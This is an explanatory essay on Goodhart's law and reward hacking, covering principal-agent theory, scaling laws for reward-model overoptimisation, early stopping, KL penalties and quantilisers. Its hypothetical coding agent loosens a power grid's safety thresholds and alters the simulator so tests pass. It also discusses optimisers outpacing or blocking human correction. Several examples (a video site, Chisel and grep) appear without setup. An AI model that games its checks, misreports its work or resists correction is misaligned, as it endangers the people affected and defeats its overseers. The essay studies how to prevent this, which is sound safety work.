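Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and reward it. Their explanation is that most jobs involve several tasks that compete for the worker's attention. For example, critics of tying teachers' pay to test scores argue that teachers will spend less time developing students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't cover.

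One of their proofs concerns a builder who renovates a home. Suppose he is content to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed, which is easy to measure, and care, which nobody can measure. The owner asks for six hours of care and two of speed, and gets them. Then she adds a bonus for finishing early. Only the hours spent on speed earn extra money, so he moves all eight to speed. If a job done without care is worthless, even a tiny bonus makes the whole job worthless, so the best bonus is zero. Economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of financial risk, but this result holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

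The result depends on the assumption that the tasks compete for the teacher's time. If drilling basic skills made it easier to teach reasoning, schools would have more reason to reward test scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit. The franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, which gives her reasons not to neglect it that a manager with a large sales bonus would lack. This fits the theory well, though other differences between owners and employees could contribute to the difference in pay.

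An employer can also restrict the competing tasks, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Meta's engineers make a similar split when they shrink only the functions that rarely run.

Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018), applies the theory to later scandals. He thinks BP's push for measurable results in oil exploration probably contributed to its Gulf of Mexico spill, because the incentives left out safety, which is harder to monitor. At the bank Wells Fargo, some managers under pressure to meet sales targets faked the measurement itself by opening accounts without their customers' knowledge. Holmstrom recommends weaker incentives in both cases. He notes that employers may do best to leave even a perfectly measured task unrewarded.

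The lesson needs adapting for AI, because a builder on a fixed wage still works and may take pride in the result, while an optimiser with no objective does nothing useful. The nearest equivalent of a small bonus is weaker optimisation pressure.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the theory to AI agents whose behaviour reflects both their designers' goals and the score. Suppose two qualities matter equally, evaluators score only one of them, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the agent would divide its effort equally between them.

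| Influence of the score on behaviour | Effort on scored quality | Effort on unscored quality | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Nine-tenths | 99% | 1% | 23% |

The agent under-invests in the unscored quality but doesn't reduce it to the minimum, because it still gives that quality some weight. Wang and Huang call this under-investment inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer qualities than people care about, though they accept that it is milder when the qualities improve together.

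They also argue that evaluation falls behind as agents get more tools, because people have to check how the tools interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950. However, counting pairs treats trivial interactions the same as vital ones. Evaluators who check the most important interactions could keep the loss small even as they cover a shrinking share of the total.

### Capable agents with fixed objectives

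Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must convey about the true goal to make a very capable agent safe. They consider consequentialist objectives, which score the outcome but not the actions that led to it. The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then works out what each possible plan would lead to and carries out the one with the highest expected score.

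To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective would reshape the world to suit it, and people would probably hate the result. They set a threshold between the values of these two outcomes and call anything below it catastrophic, even if nobody dies.

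They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its objective penalises outages and rewards code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes require a competent agent. Loosening the thresholds is proxy breakdown, because fewer outages no longer mean a safer grid, and altering the simulator is exploited measurement.

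Their main theorem puts a lower limit on the information about the true goal that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here *p* is a capable agent's chance of bringing about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for the outcome that is easiest to achieve. D measures how hard it is to pick out a good outcome, and it grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective get worse. The designer has to divide by *p* because any one safe outcome may be impossible, so the objective must in effect rank a long list of roughly 1/*p* alternatives.

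Suppose true value is at most 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and maximising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If no particular outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A large company could supply that much, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. For the coding agent, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These are guesses, and the argument that the requirement is prohibitive depends on them.

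A critic could also reject the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, meaning that learning one tells you nothing about another. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city will object to one in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the list stays long because outcomes within a group are about equally achievable. But "the grid runs much as it did yesterday" is a very broad group, and a capable agent could almost always achieve some version of it. If so, *p* is close to 1 and the list is no longer long. This seems the most serious objection, because people's preferences do follow broad patterns, although the agent would still have to learn those patterns correctly.

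The theorem also assumes an agent that maximises a fixed objective with full knowledge of its environment. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective produced by today's industrial methods. But they acknowledge that companies often stop training a system early and deploy it with frozen parameters, and that it then isn't explicitly maximising anything. The theorem doesn't settle whether such a system is safe.

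Their other result concerns weaker optimisation. They start from harmless baseline policies and let the agent maximise

λ × expected score − distance from the baseline

where λ is the optimisation pressure and the distance measures how far the agent's choices depart from the baseline ones. Suppose the baseline chooses equally between two policies that score 0 and 1. With λ at 1, the agent picks the higher-scoring policy 73% of the time. With λ at 10, it does so more than 99.99% of the time.

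Marklund and colleagues prove that, as long as some baseline policies are better than others, some objective and some positive amount of pressure give better results than the baseline, however little information the designer conveys. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It doesn't specify how much pressure is right or guarantee that the designer's existing objective will work.

### Limiting side effects and updating the objective

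One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to forbid the optimiser to change any attribute the objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the objective is then a gain for the designers. On the video site, diversity stays at 6 and well-being at 7, while revenue and engagement rise to 2.7 each, which raises the total from 15 to 18.5. The rule is hard to enforce for attributes that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising all large changes to the world instead, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to be hard to build.

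The other remedy is to let people stop the optimiser or give it a new objective at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two checks an optimiser could wipe out well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as doing so improves its objective.

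With such an optimiser, people should mention the attributes with the highest sensitivity, where extra resources currently do the most good. At the start these are revenue and engagement. Small improvements in the objective then also raise the true total, and people can choose the attributes again before the changes become large. The guarantee ends once the most sensitive unmentioned attribute is as sensitive as the mentioned ones. If the optimiser takes resources only from diversity, this happens when revenue, engagement and diversity are all 4.1 and well-being is still 7. The total is then 19.4, which is higher than at the start but below 20.

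Combining the two remedies reaches the best state. At each step, the objective includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser must keep the others unchanged.

| Attributes in the objective | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.6 | 1 | 6 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| Engagement and diversity | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 19.8 |
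| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 19.9 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

No objective in the table mentions more than two attributes, yet the designers end up losing nothing. The model's bleak result therefore depends on the objective being left unchanged as well as incomplete. Marklund and colleagues also favour continual updating, partly because the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Heo and colleagues made a simple update of this kind when they added to Chisel's tests the inputs that had crashed grep.

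Updating the objective works only if people can react faster than the optimiser changes things, and if the optimiser doesn't stop them. They also have to know how much each attribute currently matters. The video site's designers left out well-being because they could hardly measure it, but they can't decide when to put it back without some idea of how far it has fallen.

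## How losses change as optimisation gets stronger

According to Goldilocks' Law, some amount of optimisation pressure is better than none, at least for a suitable objective. To find the right amount, researchers need to know how to measure pressure and how a score's errors change as pressure grows.

### Measures of pressure

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to improve a language model's answers. The model writes n answers to a question. A reward model, trained on people's choices to predict which answers they prefer, scores all n, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Increasing n makes the optimisation for that score stronger.

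Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so there is no n to count. Researchers instead measure how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from its starting point, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, and Q is the probability that the original model gives it. The divergence is measured in nats. Suppose the original model gives each of two answers half the time. If training raises the first answer's share to 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats. If the trained model always gives the first answer, the divergence is ln 2 = 0.69 nats.

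Best-of-n selection also has a divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

The same KL divergence from the starting model can reflect very different amounts of useful change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar gain. A model can change in ways that don't affect its score, while a small, targeted change can affect the score a lot. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

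### Normal errors

Suppose each answer's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Because the true value and the error contribute equally to that variance, an answer's true value is on average half its score.

The highest of 10 normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 10 answers has an expected score of 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. The highest of 1,000 draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an expected score of 4.58 and an expected true value of 2.29.

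The real share of a high score is the variance of the true value divided by the sum of the variances of the true value and the error. If the true value had a variance of 1 and the error had a variance of 3, only a quarter of a high score would be real.

The score exceeds the true value by more as n grows, but the true value keeps rising. Extra selection does no harm here, but going from 10 answers to 1,000 takes a hundred times the work to add 1.20 to the true value.

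As optimisation gets stronger, the score also becomes a poor guide to how the top candidates rank on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normally distributed errors, the correlation between score and goal among these candidates falls towards zero, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* classes this case as benign because the goal value still rises without limit.

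That result also covers errors that depend on the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error. Without this condition, selection can do harm even when errors are normally distributed. Suppose the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4, with a covariance of −1.5, so that worse answers tend to get more flattering errors. Each extra point of score then comes with, on average, a quarter of a point less true value. Selection on this score does harm from the start, because when goal and error are jointly normal, the average true value changes in a straight line with the score and can't first rise and then fall.

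### Heavy-tailed errors

In a normal distribution, a value six standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in a billion draws. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values far more often.

A simple bug can have much the same effect. Suppose it gives one answer in 1,000 a random score in the thousands, whatever the answer's true value, while the other errors stay normal. The table shows the expected true value of the selected answer.

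| Answers to choose from | Normal errors only | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Among 100 answers, there is a 90% chance that the bug has affected none. Among 10,000, it has almost certainly affected several, and the affected answer with the highest random score wins. Because the bug affects good and bad answers alike, the winner is on average no better than an answer picked at random. Someone who tested the search with only 10 answers would probably not have noticed the bug.

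El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the metric's error is exponential, the goal rises to a plateau and stays there. When the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal rises at first, then falls back to its average without selection.

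The fall occurs because large power-law errors tend to overshoot the threshold. In one of the paper's cases, a candidate of value *g* that reaches a high threshold *m* exceeds it by (*m* − *g*)/(β − 2) on average, where a larger β means a lighter tail. With *m* at 10 and β at 4.5, a worthless candidate (*g* = 0) overshoots by 4 on average and a perfect one (*g* = 1) by 3.6. The worthless candidate overshoots by more because it needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and larger errors tend to overshoot by more. Among candidates that reach the threshold, a higher score therefore indicates lower value.

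They use such cases to warn against selecting too strictly. If score and goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about half of the candidates can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are much too strict for many scores, because the effect of selection depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions. With normally distributed errors, stricter selection would still help. When goal and error both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates the highest scores. If that is the goal, the score becomes an excellent guide at the top. In a simulation where the error had the heavier tail, the harm began only when selection was narrowed to about the top one in four million.

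Selection can also leave people worse off than a random choice if the errors favour bad options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and true value have a correlation of about 0.88 across the model's ordinary answers. A single answer has an average true value of 0.74. The highest-scoring of 4 answers averages 0.84, because selection mostly replaces the second answer with the first. The highest-scoring of 100 averages 0.47, because the hundred usually include the third answer, which scores highest.

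El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of the goal but has a heavier tail where the goal is lower, and stronger selection lowers the goal without limit. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, where errors also tend to be larger for worse options, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. The damage therefore depends on which options receive the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

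### The 2022 reward-model experiments

Gao and colleagues measured how real reward models behave as optimisation gets stronger. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

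The proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

R is the gain over the original model. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

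Suppose, using invented values, that α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula. The gain peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers. Generating more answers wastes effort and reduces the gain, but slowly. The gain is still 1.16 at 60,000 answers, and selection would do net harm only beyond about 200 billion, where the gain returns to zero.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less as optimisation got stronger. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The language model's size made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

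Independent normal errors in the proxy can't make the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

The experiments measure how far the small models depart from the gold model, which is itself a proxy for what people want. They don't measure the error in that proxy. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the small models on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for language models that can.

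### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the formula fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n selection on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This is stronger evidence than a gold model's scores, because each answer is either right or wrong. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the pattern in a typical training run, which looks healthy because its reward keeps climbing, even though scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

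But the pattern isn't universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. An inaccurate score doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly.

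Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, but the theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose the bug in the earlier example adds exactly 100 points to an answer's normal score. A very large search then finds several affected answers and picks the best of them. The expected true value is about 1.6 for the best of 100, 0.6 for the best of 3,000 and 1.1 for the best of 10,000, so it changes direction twice.

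The relation to training data is clearer than it was in 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each could reach with up to 8,192 answers. Their theory predicts that

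largest gain ∝ √(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. If K is the smaller, more optimisation helps. If ln M is the smaller, the data contain too little information to justify going further. Ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n selection means ten times as many answers. The return on data is poor. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

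The predicted dependence on M fitted well, and the results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. The exact curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as the square root of ln M, and slightly better when a third of the labels were wrong.

The theory also doesn't explain why gold scores fall. To prove that the limit is roughly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that is the best possible estimate from the data. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort but does no harm. In practice, the harm comes from reward models that score unusual answers wrongly but with high confidence.

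### A geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that does not require random error. It describes a policy, an agent's rule for choosing actions, by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, usually in many dimensions. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

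Suppose a cleaning robot can clean at most one room and move at most three pieces of furniture. Its proxy reward is 2 × rooms + furniture. Its owners don't want furniture moved, so their true reward is 2 × rooms − furniture. The angle between the two reward vectors, (2, 1) and (2, −1), is about 53 degrees.

| Stage | Rooms cleaned | Furniture moved | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
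| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room limit reached | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Proxy maximised | 1 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

At first the robot cleans more and moves more furniture, in the ratio that raises the proxy fastest, and the true reward rises too. Once there is nothing left to clean, it can raise the proxy further only by moving more furniture, so the true reward falls. The proxy was just as wrong at the beginning, but its error did no net harm until the robot reached that limit.

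Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. A fall was less likely when the angle between the proxy and true reward was small. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so 19.3% is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

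### Stopping early

The obvious remedy is to stop training before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for people who can't observe the true reward but know that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector.

For the robot, that length is √5, or 2.24, and the sine of 53 degrees is 0.8, so the threshold is 1.79. The robot gains 2.24 per unit on the first stretch but only 1 on the second, so it stops when it has cleaned the room, with a true reward of 1.5. If its designers had wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.76 and the robot would have moved all the furniture.

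With a correct limit on the angle, the rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments. But it stops the optimisation when any true reward within the angle could fall, even though most would have kept rising. If the owners mildly liked moved furniture, with a true reward of 2 × rooms + 0.5 × furniture, stopping would earn them 2.25 instead of 3.5. In the experiments, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs an estimate of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation for large systems.

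If people can check some results against the true reward, they can look for the peak directly. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, chooses n using a sample of answers with both proxy and true-reward scores. It needs this sample only once, but the true-reward scores have to come from a judge that people trust more than the proxy.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, so developers need a principled limit on it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives this some support by suggesting that the four variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear one after another as optimisation pressure rises. A system that passes every test at low pressure may therefore fail in a new way at higher pressure. Maier and colleagues go further and call the strong form of the law the plausible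 default, but the evidence doesn't settle whether it is. Where people can measure the outcome they care about, they can find where it peaks by checking as they go. The argument for a principled limit is most convincing where they can't measure the outcome, or where the first failure would be irreversible.

Developers who stop can also collect new comparisons, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds adds β*d* ln *k* to the gain, if the formula's coefficients stay the same in each round. Going from one round to two would then add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a later analysis in which retraining slowed the decline, again with diminishing gains.

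### Penalties for moving away

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model during training instead of stopping at a fixed point. The formula behind Goldilocks' Law includes a similar penalty. A larger penalty keeps the model closer to behaviour that people already trust, but it also limits real improvement. In Aouad and colleagues' model, no policy within K nats of the original can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations of true reward, so a policy within 2 nats can gain at most 2 standard deviations.

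The penalty may have no more effect than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, but they caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the errors have heavy tails. A model can behave as before almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous false score. Suppose the original model gives an answer that scores a million once in a trillion times, and training raises this to once in 100,000. The average score rises by 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, compared with 1.4 for choosing the best of 10. The penalty barely increases, and the model's answers are on average no better than before.

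If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, this trick doesn't work, and relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. That is reassuring about those two models, but their errors are probably not independent of quality, and future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit, like the flattened score for GPU kernels, also rules out this particular failure.

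Soft best-of-n, a variant of best-of-n selection, picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. When Khalaf and colleagues made a proxy misleading for only the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary selection when there were about 50 or more answers to choose from. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested several degrees of softness for robots, with 75 candidate actions, but no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

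*From Curiosity to Caution* penalises unfamiliar answers individually. A second model learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and an answer loses points when the prediction is poor. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as n, the number of sampled answers, grew. Because the best answer can be an unfamiliar one, any such penalty will sometimes rule it out.

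### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, called a quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from options that a trusted source might produce, such as the actions of competent people. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*.

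If *q* is 1%, the quantiliser makes no option more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If people cause a disaster in one decision out of 100,000, the quantiliser causes one in at most one out of 1,000. This guarantee holds however wrong the score is and however many options there are.

In the example with the bug that gives random scores, the bug affects one answer in 1,000, and those answers make up a tenth of the top 1%. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% gets an expected true value of about 1.7, compared with 1.60 for the best of 100 and zero for the best of 10,000. Without the bug, the quantiliser does worse than the best of 10,000, getting 1.9 compared with 2.7.

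A smaller *q* removes this protection. The top 0.1% would contain only affected answers, with an average value of zero. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a similar limit for an agent that picks at random among states with a high enough observed reward. The guarantee offers no protection once states with false rewards could fill the whole group. Designers therefore need some idea of how common the faults are before they choose *q*.

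Quantilisers also need a trusted source that is safe. *When to use quantilization* bases the method on the assumption that teachers may leave some failures out of their reward function, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If teachers often make an unmentioned mistake that raises the score, a quantiliser will make it even more often. The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. With *q* at 1%, a disaster that requires two separate bad choices can become up to 10,000 times as likely.
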